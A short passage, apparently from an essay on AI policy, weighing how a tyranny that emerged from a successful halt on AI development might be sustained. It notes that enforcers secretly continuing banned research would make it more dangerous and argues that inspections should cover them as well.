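A tyranny that grew out of a successful halt would also lack a superintelligence. It could use existing AI to watch its citizens, but it would probably still depend on human soldiers and officials, who could turn against it. That would make it less likely to last than a regime with an obedient robot army. It would become more dangerous if the enforcers secretly continued the research they had banned for everyone else, so inspections would have to cover them too.
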